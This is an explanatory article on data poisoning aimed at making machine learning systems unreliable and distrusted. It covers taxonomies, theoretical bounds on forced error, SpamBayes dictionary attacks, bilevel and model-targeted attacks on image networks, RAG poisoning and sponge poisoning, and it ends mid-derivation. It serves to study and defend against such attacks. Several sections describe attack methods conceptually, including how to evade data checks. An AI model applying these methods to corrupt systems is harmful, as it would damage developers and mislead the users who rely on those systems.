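# Data poisoning meant to make an AI system unreliable and distrusted

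## What this kind of poisoning is and how it differs from a backdoor

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine learning system learns from, or of the documents it consults when it answers, to change how it behaves. One well-studied form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. A cruder form aims to make the system fail so often, or so visibly, that people stop relying on it. The two forms require different corrupted data and succeed under nearly opposite conditions, because a backdoor has to stay hidden until it is used, while the cruder attack works only if people notice the failures.

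A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, a developer collects examples that each pair an input with the correct answer (a photograph and the word "dog", say). A loss function scores the model's answers, typically giving zero for a correct answer and more for a worse one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over the whole training set as small as possible. The developer then tries the model on a test set of examples that weren't used in training. The share it gets right is its test accuracy, and if that is high enough, the developer releases the model.

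Releasing a model because it scored well assumes that later inputs will resemble the training data, an assumption that *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls stationarity. Someone who can write part of the training data can break that assumption on purpose. The poison rate is the amount of poisoned data relative to the training set.

Many chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for each question and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes its answer from them. An attacker can poison such a system without access to training, by planting a document where the search will find it. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, lists "RAG Poisoning" separately from "Training Data Poisoning". A planted document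 affects the system's answers only while it stays in the collection and the search keeps returning it, whereas the effects of poisoned training data can persist in a model after the data has been removed.

### From four cells to three kinds

Barreno and colleagues had intrusion detection in mind, meaning software that watches network traffic and flags attacks. They sorted attacks on such software by three properties. One is influence: the attacker either shapes the training (they call this "causative") or only probes the finished system. The other two are the kind of damage and its breadth, and for attacks on training they cross like this:

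| | Integrity: hostile input gets through | Availability: errors pile up |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | One particular intrusion passes as normal | The system becomes unusable for one person or service |
| **Indiscriminate** | Some intrusion or other passes as normal | The system becomes unusable altogether |

The bottom right cell describes a precursor of the attacks covered here. Barreno and colleagues observed that an attacker might use such an attack to force the administrator to switch the detector off. Four years later, in *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues wrote that users who detect the failures "may lose confidence in the system and abandon it", and added that undetected failures can be even riskier.

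Researchers now more often divide poisoning into three kinds. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses them to organise a survey of more than a hundred papers. The same team's shorter overview, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), illustrates them with a model that distinguishes dogs from parrots.

- **Indiscriminate poisoning** worsens the model on ordinary inputs in general. The attacker relabels some of the dogs as parrots and some of the parrots as dogs, which skews the boundary between the two classes, and the model makes more mistakes on all the photographs that come afterwards.
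- **Targeted poisoning** aims at a wrong output on particular chosen inputs. The model still sorts nearly everything correctly, but it takes one specific dog for a parrot.
- **Backdoor poisoning** ties the wrong output to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to any input. The attacker puts a yellow sticker on a small share of the training photographs and labels them all "parrot". From then on a dog with a yellow sticker is a parrot to the model, and a dog without one is still a dog.

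### The difference as objectives

The survey writes each kind as an optimisation problem, and the formulas show the difference more exactly than the names do. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the attacker's contribution, and $\theta^\star$ the parameters that training produces from the two together. Let $V$ be a set of ordinary inputs with their correct answers. In indiscriminate poisoning the attacker designs $D_p$ so as to

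$$\max \; L(V, \theta^\star)$$

that is, to make the average loss on ordinary inputs as large as possible. In targeted poisoning the attacker's problem is

$$\min \; L(V, \theta^\star) + L(V_t, \theta^\star)$$

where $V_t$ holds the chosen inputs, paired with the wrong answers that the attacker wants. A small second term therefore means that the model errs where the attacker wishes. The first term has changed direction: the attacker now works to keep the model good on everything else. A backdoor has the same formula, except that $V_t$ contains inputs carrying the trigger.

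This reversal affects how much of the training data an attacker must poison. An indiscriminate attacker tries to raise the model's loss on ordinary data, while training lowers it on data of the same sort, so every clean example left in the training set counteracts the attack. A backdoor meets little of this resistance because clean data rarely contains the trigger and so rarely contradicts the behavior the attacker planted. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Zhe and Sakuma (2025) list typical poison rates for published attacks on image classifiers as under 10% of the training set for backdoors and targeted poisoning, and up to 100% for attacks on general accuracy. Cinà and colleagues (2022) thought it still unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage large neural networks under practical conditions.

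### Who has to notice

A backdoor is useful to the attacker only while it stays hidden. The attacker means to use it later, perhaps only once, and a defender who finds it first can retrain or discard the model. The attacker therefore keeps the term $L(V, \theta^\star)$ small. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and then checks it on test data the firm has never seen. A backdoored model passes this check if its ordinary accuracy is high, because the customer does not know which trigger to test.

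Unlike a backdoor, poisoning meant to make users or operators stop relying on a system has to cause errors that people notice. A wrong answer that nobody recognises as wrong may do great harm, but it does not give anyone a reason to stop using the system.

The operator may notice the damage from this kind of poisoning before the public does. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, that poisoning of general performance usually shows up in standard metrics, such as accuracy, that developers already monitor. A developer who sees the score collapse before release can hold the model back. An attacker who wants the public to lose faith therefore has to cause failures that don't show up in testing but that the public notices. One way is to poison the system after testing, through documents that a retrieval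 system fetches or new data that a system continues to learn from. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that continuous learning makes attacks on training easier, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

Poisoning can harm a developer even when it is caught early, and MITRE treats that harm as a goal in its own right. Under "Erode AI Model Integrity", MITRE describes adversaries who degrade a model's performance with corrupted inputs "to erode confidence in the system over time". The victim may then waste time and money trying to repair the system and doing its work by hand. Under "Erode Dataset Integrity", the adversary poisons part of a dataset to make it less useful and less trusted, and to make its users "waste resources correcting errors". These definitions include confidence and wasted effort, while the academic formulas include only the model's loss. MITRE also grades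 how far each technique has progressed in practice. It rates the model entry "Realized" and the dataset entry one step lower, at "Demonstrated". The higher grade is weak evidence about poisoning itself, because the model entry covers any hostile input that degrades performance, including input sent to a finished model.

### Accuracy, service and trust

Research on this kind of poisoning tends to conflate three kinds of damage: lower accuracy, loss of service and loss of trust. Lower accuracy is a property of the model and can be measured with a test set. Loss of service concerns access to the system, and Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as interference with "timely and reliable access" to it. Loss of trust is a change in how people see the system, so testing the model can't detect it.

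In early spam filters, loss of accuracy and loss of service were nearly the same thing, because a legitimate message wrongly marked as spam never arrived. The 2010 version of the Berkeley taxonomy therefore ties availability to false positives of this sort. A chatbot can become less accurate while still answering promptly, and users may trust it as much as before if they have no way to check its answers. MITRE keeps separate entries for "Denial of AI Service" and for "Reputational Harm", which it describes as damage to public perception of, and trust in, an organisation.

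Researchers use "availability" in different senses. Vassilev and colleagues use "availability poisoning" for indiscriminate damage to a model's performance, and they also class attacks that drain energy or cause delay under availability. Zhe and Sakuma use "availability attack" only for changes to existing training images that are too slight for a viewer to see, with no new images added. These attacks usually have to alter every image in the set. The person altering them is typically the data's owner, who wants to stop others from training on it, and the result is called unlearnable data. Zhe and Sakuma use "indiscriminate data poisoning" for attacks that add new samples or change existing ones without such limits. The claim that availability attacks need 100% of the data therefore applies only to Zhe and Sakuma's narrower category, not to poisoning in general.

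### Borderline cases

**A trigger that produces gibberish.** An attacker can train a language model to write nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears, as researchers have done in experiments. This is a backdoor, since the model works normally on everything else, but the effect looks more like a breakdown because the attacker has not chosen any particular answer. In the terms of Cinà and colleagues' survey, the attack is "error-generic", meaning any wrong output will do, rather than "error-specific", meaning it aims at one wrong output.

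Whether it could damage trust depends on who types the phrase. If a fraction $q$ of ordinary requests contains it, the average loss is

$$(1-q)\,L_{\text{clean}} + q\,L_{\text{trigger}}$$

If the trigger is a secret string of characters, $q$ is practically zero, and the public never sees the fault unless the attacker demonstrates it. If the trigger is a common phrase, $q$ is appreciable and the backdoor becomes more like indiscriminate poisoning, but the developer's own tests are also likely to contain the phrase.

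**Poisoning that slows a model down.** Here service suffers while the answers stay right. The attack exploits a saving built into some specialised chips. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and many neurons output exactly zero. Multiplying by zero is wasted work, so the chips skip it. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, cite a measurement that 44% of a network's operations, on average, are of this useless kind. Their attack makes the neurons fire so that the chip has nothing to skip. During training the attacker minimises

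$$\sum_{D} L \;-\; \lambda \sum_{P} E$$

where $P$ is a small part of the training set, $E$ estimates how many neurons fire, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. The first sum keeps the model accurate and the second rewards activity. Earlier work had measured activity by the size of the neurons' outputs. Cinà and colleagues count instead how many outputs differ from zero, because large outputs conflict with a standard training penalty on large parameters, and a network can have every neuron firing faintly without losing accuracy.

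The result nearly cancelled the chips' advantage on all inputs, and the share of samples in $P$ made little difference. An attacker could also tune the model to stay just under a customer's stated energy limit. That makes the attack suitable for the outsourced training described above, where an ordinary indiscriminate attack would fail the accuracy check. It corrupts the training procedure (a few of the parameter updates) more than the data. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025), by contrast, energy use and delay rose with the proportion of sponge samples in the training data, and removing parts of the network reduced both. The paper describes the poisoned model as working correctly but also reports a marked fall in accuracy with a tenth of the data poisoned, so it is weak evidence that the slowdown comes without errors.

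Users may well abandon a slow model because it responds late or drains the battery, but slowness gives them no particular reason to doubt its answers.

Steering a model means making it give an answer the attacker has chosen, and an absurd enough answer can discredit the tool. The formal definitions class steering as targeted poisoning, because only a few inputs go wrong and average accuracy hardly changes. But a screenshot of one ridiculous answer can reach people who have never used the product. The attacker may have intended that, or may have wanted people to believe the answer and overdone it. The attack works the same way in both cases. Cinà and colleagues mention extremists who fed Google's image search photographs of wheeled ovens under an antisemitic label. The extremists' evident purpose was to spread the slur, though anyone who saw the result could also have thought less of the search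 engine. Calling such a case poisoning aimed at trust requires evidence of what the attacker wanted, which the poisoned data seldom contains.

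## What theory says about the damage bad data can force

An attacker who wants a bad model cannot set its parameters directly. The attacker chooses data, and the defender's own training turns that data into parameters. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. In the same notation as before, with the ordinary inputs $V$ as a validation set, the attacker's problem is

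$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V,\theta^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star\in\arg\min_\theta\; L(D\cup D_p,\theta)$$

The condition on the right is ordinary training, which the defender carries out correctly. To compare two candidate sets of poison, the attacker has to work out what model each would produce after training. One optimisation is therefore nested inside another, which mathematicians call a two-level or bilevel problem.

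### Why simple models are easier to attack

Suppose the attacker has a poisoned example $z$ and wants to know which small change to it would raise the validation loss. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL(V,\theta^\star)}{dz}=\frac{\partial L(V,\theta^\star)}{\partial\theta^\star}\cdot\frac{d\theta^\star}{dz}$$

The first factor is easy to compute. The second is how much the trained model would change if this one example had been slightly different.

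For a convex loss, whose graph is shaped like a bowl, there is a shortcut. Training ends at the bottom of the bowl, where the slope is zero. Changing the example moves the bottom, but the slope there must still be zero, and that requirement yields a formula:

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{dz}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta^\star)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $H$ is the curvature of the total training loss (the loss must curve upwards in every direction for $H$ to have an inverse). The attacker can improve the poison step by step without retraining the model each time. According to Lu and colleagues, early attacks on convex models did this calculation exactly.

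A neural network's loss has long flat stretches, where $H$ may have no inverse, and many minima, so a small change to the data can send training to a different one. $H$ is also far too large to write down for a network with millions of parameters. Attackers therefore use approximations, such as simulating a few steps of training and tracing the poison's effect through them. This makes failed attacks on neural networks hard to interpret, since the network may be robust to poisoning or the attacker may have searched badly.

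Another simplification is to have the attacker maximise the same training loss that the defender minimises, so that only one function is involved. But that function includes the loss on the poison, so the attacker can increase it by adding examples that no model could fit, even if the model still works well on real inputs.

### A floor under the error

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on how well any learner can withstand bad data. In their setting, each training example is honest with probability $1-\eta$, and with probability $\eta$ an adversary supplies any input with any label. Once $\eta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$.

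A spam filter illustrates a simplified version of the proof. Take 10,000 honest messages, of which 100 are copies of a certain newsletter, and suppose nothing else in the mail indicates whether the newsletter is spam. The attacker adds 100 more copies with the wrong label. Whichever label is correct, the training data now contains 100 copies labelled "spam" and 100 labelled "wanted", so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means misjudging 1% of all honest mail. The poison is 100 messages out of 10,100, or 0.99%, which is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon=1\%$.

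In general the labels balance when $(1-\eta)\varepsilon=\eta$. Solving for the error gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The right-hand side is also the ratio of poisoned to clean data, so the forced error equals the poison rate measured as a fraction of the clean data.

The result holds for any algorithm, any number of examples and any amount of computing time, so collecting more data doesn't help if the poisoned share stays the same. It assumes that the attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. It also assumes a worst-case distribution, in which a contested input appears exactly often enough for the attack to work. A real dataset may contain nothing so ambiguous, and a good learner might then have a lower error rate than the theorem's bound, which only limits what can be guaranteed in advance for every dataset.

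Careless labelling does much less harm than malice at the same rate. If annotators flip each label independently with probability $\eta$, a rule with true error $e$ disagrees with the flipped labels at a rate of

$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,e$$

For $\eta$ below one half, this grows with $e$, so the best rule still has the fewest disagreements. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this preserved ordering as the reason learning still works under random noise. Many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy despite random noise, a standard result cited in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). The adversary does more damage by putting all the false labels in one place.

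Recent work shows that randomising can halve this floor. The newsletter argument assumes that the filter gives every copy the same answer. A filter that tossed a coin for each copy would be wrong on only half of them, whichever rule was true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, constructed an algorithm that achieves this halved error, $\tfrac12\cdot\eta/(1-\eta)$, in general and from a reasonable amount of data. This settled a question posed in 1999. Blanc also observes that the higher floor depends on a single input that appears many times in the data. Without such inputs, a predictor with fixed answers can do about as well as one that randomises.

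Attackers can force more error if they can replace clean examples instead of only adding false ones. Under this kind of attack, which theorists call "nasty noise", the minimum error for fixed answers rises to $2\eta$.

| Poisoned share of all data | Forced error, fixed answers | Forced error, randomised answers | Forced error, fixed answers, attacker can also replace clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
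| 1% | 1.01% | 0.51% | 2% |
| 3% | 3.09% | 1.55% | 6% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 20% |

An attacker who targets one particular test input can force far more error on it. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that such an attacker can force an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the poison rate and $d$ measures how flexible the learner's class of rules is. With $\eta=0.01\%$ and $d=100$, that comes to 10%, before a constant factor that may be well below one. The corresponding lower bound for general damage is about 0.01%. This result is consistent with practice, where low poison rates are enough for targeted attacks.

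All of these floors apply to the best possible learner, and ordinary learners can do far worse. Blanc notes that a learner which picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes reaches $\eta/(1-\eta)$, but only with plentiful data and a true rule among the candidates, and finding the best rule may take impractically long. Most training minimises a smoother loss instead, and some smooth losses let one absurd example outweigh all the honest ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. Diochnos also gives a simple example in which minimising training mistakes produces a "catastrophically bad hypothesis" under a fairly modest poisoning budget.

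### Ceilings on the damage after filtering

A defender who discards suspicious examples before training will want to know the worst that could still get through. Testing the filter against known attacks can't settle that, because someone may invent a better one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculate a ceiling on the damage, which they call a certificate. Their defender fixes a set $F$ of acceptable examples, throws out everything else and trains a convex classifier on the remainder. If the attacker adds $\epsilon$ poisoned examples for each clean one, then approximately

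$$\text{worst test loss}\;\le\;\min_\theta\Big[\,L(D,\theta)+\epsilon\max_{z\in F}\ell(z,\theta)\Big]$$

where $L(D,\theta)$ is the average loss on the clean data. The argument starts from the model's loss on clean data and adds its loss on the poison. Losses are never negative, so the sum can only be too high. The shortcut that misleads an attacker is thus safe for a defender who wants an overestimate. For any fixed model, moreover, the worst possible poison is just the single worst acceptable example, repeated as often as the budget allows. That is why the formula needs a maximum over one example and not over whole datasets.

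Every choice of $\theta$ gives a valid ceiling, and an algorithm searches for the lowest. It finds the worst acceptable example for the current model, adjusts the model to handle that example better, and repeats. The examples it finds together form an attack. With a convex loss and enough data, this attack raises the training loss nearly to the ceiling, so the ceiling is not far above the worst training loss an attacker can cause.

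The certificate assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to resemble test loss, and that the filter does not throw out clean examples that matter.

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class and removes any example too far from it. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, they could certify an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and 10% for telling dogs from fish. On a collection of film reviews, only 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%, despite the same kind of filter. The reviews have 89,527 distinct words as features, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives an attacker plenty of room to create harmful examples that pass the filter. The error rose by 11 points, while the floor for that amount of poison is 3%, so an ordinary learner can fall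 well short of the best one.

Unlike the idealised filter, a real one has to estimate the centres from data that already contain the poison, so an attacker can shift the centres and get examples past the filter that it would otherwise have caught. At 30 poisoned examples per 100, this raised the error on ones and sevens from 1% to 40%. At 5 per 100 or fewer, the upper bound on the error stayed low.

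Computing a certificate requires the clean data, which a defender under attack presumably lacks, so it is a tool for comparing designs beforehand. The method also does not carry over to neural networks, where an attacker might trap training in a poor local minimum. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) lists as an open question whether the method could cover other filters, such as one that discards examples with high loss.

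### A threshold for reaching a chosen model

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) work backwards from a set of bad parameters $\theta$ and ask how much poisoned data it would take to make training produce them.

Training can stop at $\theta$ only if the average gradient is zero, meaning that no small change of the parameters would lower the loss. Write $g(D)$ for the average gradient on the clean data at $\theta$, $g(D_p)$ for the average on the poison, and $\epsilon$ for the amount of poison relative to the clean set. The condition is

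$$g(D)+\epsilon\,g(D_p)=0$$

The clean data push the parameters away from $\theta$, and the poison has to push back equally hard. Whether a small amount of poison can do this depends on how hard a single poisoned example can push.

In least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors, there is no limit. An example far enough from the line pushes as hard as the attacker likes, and any positive amount of poison is enough. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, there is a limit. Let $t$ be the confidence with which $\theta$ classifies a poisoned example correctly (negative if it gets the example wrong). The useful part of the push, measured along $\theta$ itself, is $t/(1+e^t)$. An example near the boundary contributes little because $t$ is small. One that the model already gets right with great confidence contributes little because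 its loss has nearly vanished. The maximum lies between the two and is about 0.28, a number mathematicians write as $W(1/e)$. Hence the threshold

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta,\,g(D)\rangle}{W(1/e)},\;0\right\}$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product of the two vectors. Below $\tau$, no poison of any kind can produce $\theta$. If the inner product is 0.028, for example, the attacker needs about 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The calculation involves no training at all. On a toy dataset, the attack that Lu and colleagues built on this condition brought accuracy from 100% down to zero, but only once the poison rate had reached the threshold.

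For ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, they chose parameters that lowered accuracy by about 22 points and computed $\tau=1.29$, or 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. The dataset has ten classes, but they used the constant for two because they found it a better guide in practice. The strict ten-class threshold is about a quarter as large, or roughly one poisoned image for every three clean ones. For neural networks, an attack must pass at least the strict threshold to produce the chosen parameters, but passing it may not be enough.

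Poisoning below $\tau$ can still do damage. The threshold applies to one target, and other parameters that are nearly as bad may take much less poison to reach. The same paper reports sizeable losses of accuracy on this network at poison rates far below $\tau$.

### How damage grows with the poison rate

Floors, ceilings and thresholds all assume an attacker who chooses the poison well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, keep the type of poison fixed and vary only its share $\epsilon$ of all the training text. They measure damage by $\Delta$, the relative rise in a language model's perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

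If everything in the problem is smooth, the damage should grow with the square of the amount of poison, $\epsilon$, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\epsilon$. Because the clean model minimizes the loss, the loss is nearly flat around it, and a move of that size raises the loss only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$.

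This is much milder than Kearns and Li's lower bound on error, which is proportional to the fraction of poisoned data, but the two results don't conflict. Kearns and Li let the adversary choose the data distribution, and they measure error by counting wrong predictions. That count can jump suddenly when poisoned data tips a tie between two labels.

In training runs with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, Halder and colleagues found a power law, $\Delta\approx C\epsilon^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$ that drifted with model size and training time. They prove that smooth theory cannot generally produce such an exponent. Their explanation is that some of what a model must learn lies in rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of these examples loses some of that information, but allowing more influence also lets in more poison, and the best compromise shifts as the poison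 rate changes.

Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression problem with this property exactly. In one case, damage grows as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ when clean data are scarce relative to the number of parameters, and as $\epsilon$ when they are abundant. Cutting the poison rate 100-fold would then reduce the damage 10-fold when clean data are scarce and 100-fold when they are abundant, compared with 10,000-fold under the smooth theory. When the extremes are wilder still, the exponent can instead be larger when data are scarce. Extending these results to real language models depends on modelling assumptions that the researchers leave unproven, and they say that very low poison rates need further experiments.

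### Loss and what people see

These results measure only losses and error rates. Two poisoned models can both have a 1% error rate even if one spreads its mistakes over rare inputs and the other gets the same popular newsletter wrong every time. If mistakes are independent, someone who asks a system with a 1% error rate 100 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The formulas don't include the probability that this person notices a wrong answer, and perplexity is even further removed from what users see.

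## Experiments on spam filters and image models

People can switch off a spam filter at any time, so spam filtering is a natural place to study whether poisoned data can drive people away from a tool. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack with that aim. Spammers earn money only if people see their advertisements, and they usually disguise each message to get it past the filter. Nelson and colleagues instead made the filter mark so much wanted mail as spam that, they reasoned, the victim would disable it or at least have to search the spam folder regularly, and would see more spam in either case.

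### The attack on SpamBayes

The filter was SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that trains one copy on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it about once a week. An attacker can then poison the training data by sending email. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its header, and that every attack message would be labelled as spam in the training data. That label is correct, so checking for mislabelled messages would not reveal the attack.

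SpamBayes gives every word $w$ a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

$$P(w)=\frac{s}{s+h}$$

Here $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and $h$ is the same share for legitimate messages. (The program also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, which the example below leaves out.)

Suppose the training data hold 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "scaffolding" occurs in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Its score is 2/22, or 0.09. The attacker now sends 101 messages that all contain it. The word appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score becomes

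$$\frac{103/5101}{103/5101+20/5000}\approx0.83$$

The word "meeting", which occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, also starts at 0.09. The same 101 attack messages raise it only to 0.23, because 101 extra spam messages outnumber 20 legitimate ones but not 500.

SpamBayes scores a message by taking up to 150 of its words with the most extreme scores and combining them into one number with a standard statistical test. A message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure". A message with ten such words, each at 0.09, scores almost zero. If the attack raises all ten to 0.83, the message scores 0.99 and goes to the spam folder. If five of them are common words that rise only to 0.23 and the other five rise to 0.83, the message scores 0.63 and is "unsure". Nelson and colleagues treat "unsure" as nearly as bad as "spam" for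 legitimate mail, since the user has to sort those messages by hand.

The best attack message contains every word the victim's correspondents might use, because adding a word to the message does not change the score of any other word. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which words they will use. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack with all possible words.

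The experiments tested these attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the archive of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The ideal attack quickly sent all legitimate mail to the spam folder.

The attack was larger than it sounds at 1% of messages, because each attack message contained an entire word list, while an ordinary message in the test had roughly 290 tokens (words and similar pieces of text). Nelson and colleagues note that when the Usenet attack made up 2% of messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together. This bulk did not dilute the attack, because SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word. But it would make the attack messages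 easy to recognise by their size. A defence in the same paper, which measured each message's effect on the filter, caught every attack message in a small trial.

Nelson and colleagues inferred that victims would stop using the filter, writing that with 1% poison "most users will gain no advantage from continued use of the filter". The inference seems reasonable for a filter that misfiles a third of wanted mail, but the experiment measured only the misfiling and involved no users.

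The same paper includes an attack in which a company tries to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam full of the rival's names and products. In the tests, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the rival's email changed the filter's classification of it 60% of the time. The attack depends on the customer continuing to trust the filter, because a customer who had lost faith in it would search the spam folder and find the bid.

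Similar attacks already existed in network security. Nelson and colleagues describe one by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a program that writes rules for blocking internet worms. The attackers first sent traffic that made Autograph treat their machine as suspicious, then sent traffic resembling normal use. Autograph wrote rules to block traffic of that kind, which shut out legitimate users.

### Neural networks and poison prepared in advance

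SpamBayes is easy to poison because it scores each word separately. A neural network's parameters work together, so an attacker can't damage it piece by piece. Early experiments on networks also tended to use small datasets, which made the attacks look stronger than they were.

In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues tested several attacks on two complete image collections. MNIST contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. The researchers set aside 30% of the training images to guide the attack. The attacker knew the training data, the type of model and the training procedure, and added poisoned images equal in number to 3% of the clean training set.

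Lu and colleagues' own attack uses a second neural network to make the poison. This network takes real images and returns altered versions with the original, correct labels. They first train it simply to reproduce its input, so that the poison starts out looking like ordinary images. Skipping this preparation made the attack weaker and more suspicious-looking. The victim network then takes 20 training steps for each step that improves the poison, so the attacker keeps seeing how the victim would respond. At the end, they discard that victim and train a fresh one on the clean and poisoned images together.

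Lu and colleagues published a stronger attack in 2023, based on the condition for reaching a chosen set of bad parameters. The table gives test accuracy with 3% poison, as a percentage:

| Data and model | No poison | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 90.83 | 89.56 | 69.38 |
| MNIST, small image network | 99.13 | 99.12 | 98.02 | 89.58 |
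| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 94.79 | 89.41 | 81.22 |

The 2022 attack raised ResNet-18's error rate from about 5% to nearly 11%. A developer would consider that serious damage, but a user would still get a right answer about nine times out of ten. The 2023 attack raised the network's error rate to almost 20%.

Flipping labels, the simplest form of poisoning, barely reduced the networks' accuracy. Even when Lu and colleagues added one falsely labelled image for every clean one, accuracy on MNIST fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

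Lu and colleagues also found that larger training sets were harder to poison. With the poison rate fixed at 3%, two older attacks on the task of telling 1s from 7s did less damage as the training set grew. One of these attacks had worked against networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. On the full collection, it lowered the small image network's accuracy by 0.09 points after 2,153 hours of computing. The 2022 attack did about twelve times as much damage in 75 hours. Against ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it took 162 hours, with the work split among eight graphics processors. CIFAR-10 is tiny compared with the collections developers gather from the web, so computing times like these are an obstacle in themselves.

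Most of the harm came from the first few per cent of poison. With the 2023 attack, ResNet-18 lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy at 3% poison, 16 at 10%, and 18 when there was as much poison as clean data. Even then, its accuracy stayed far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model has to guess which type to target. In the 2022 tests, poison designed against logistic regression lowered the small image network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison designed against the image network worked on all three types of MNIST model that Lu and colleagues tried, which suggests that such an attacker would do better to target the more complex model.

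### The price of looking normal

Many developers no longer train an image model from scratch. They take a feature extractor, a large network that someone else has trained to turn an image into a list of numbers, and train only a simple classifier on top. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, poisoned the classifier's training data. The extractor was clean and did not change during training.

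The remaining classifier is a simple model, so the attack should work better on it, and at first it did. With 3% poison, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell 29.5 points, from 89.71% to 60.17%. But the poisoned images looked like random noise, and their pixel values were about a hundred times larger than those of real images, so any check of the data would have caught them. When the researchers limited pixel values to the normal range and penalised the attack for departing from real photographs, accuracy fell only 2.5 points, to 87.21%.

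The researchers then split the attack into stages, first working out which lists of numbers would mislead the classifier and then searching for ordinary-looking images that the extractor would turn into similar lists. This brought accuracy down to 83.41%. The attack worked better when the extractor had been trained on a different dataset, which is a common arrangement. Accuracy then fell from 93.03% to 71.50%, though about a tenth of the poisoned images still had abnormal pixel values.

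The 2023 attack had a milder version of the same problem. Limiting its poison to the range of the clean data cut the damage to the small MNIST network from 9.55 points to 5.87. Reported results for indiscriminate poisoning therefore depend heavily on how much the poison is allowed to differ from real data, and the poison rate alone is a poor guide to how hard the attack would be to spot.

### Random guessing with 1% poison

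In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) reduced a neural network to random guessing with only 1% poisoned data, a much stronger effect than in the experiments above. They describe this as the first time data poisoning alone had done so, but they assume a much more capable attacker than the earlier experiments did.

Networks usually train on small batches of examples. For each batch, the computer calculates the average gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and then moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Bouaziz and colleagues let the attacker see the current parameters at every step and add newly made poison to every batch.

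An attacker might try to make training run backwards. Let $g$ be the average gradient of the clean examples, $p$ that of the poisoned ones, and $\alpha$ the share of poison in the whole batch. Training goes backwards if the batch average points against $g$:

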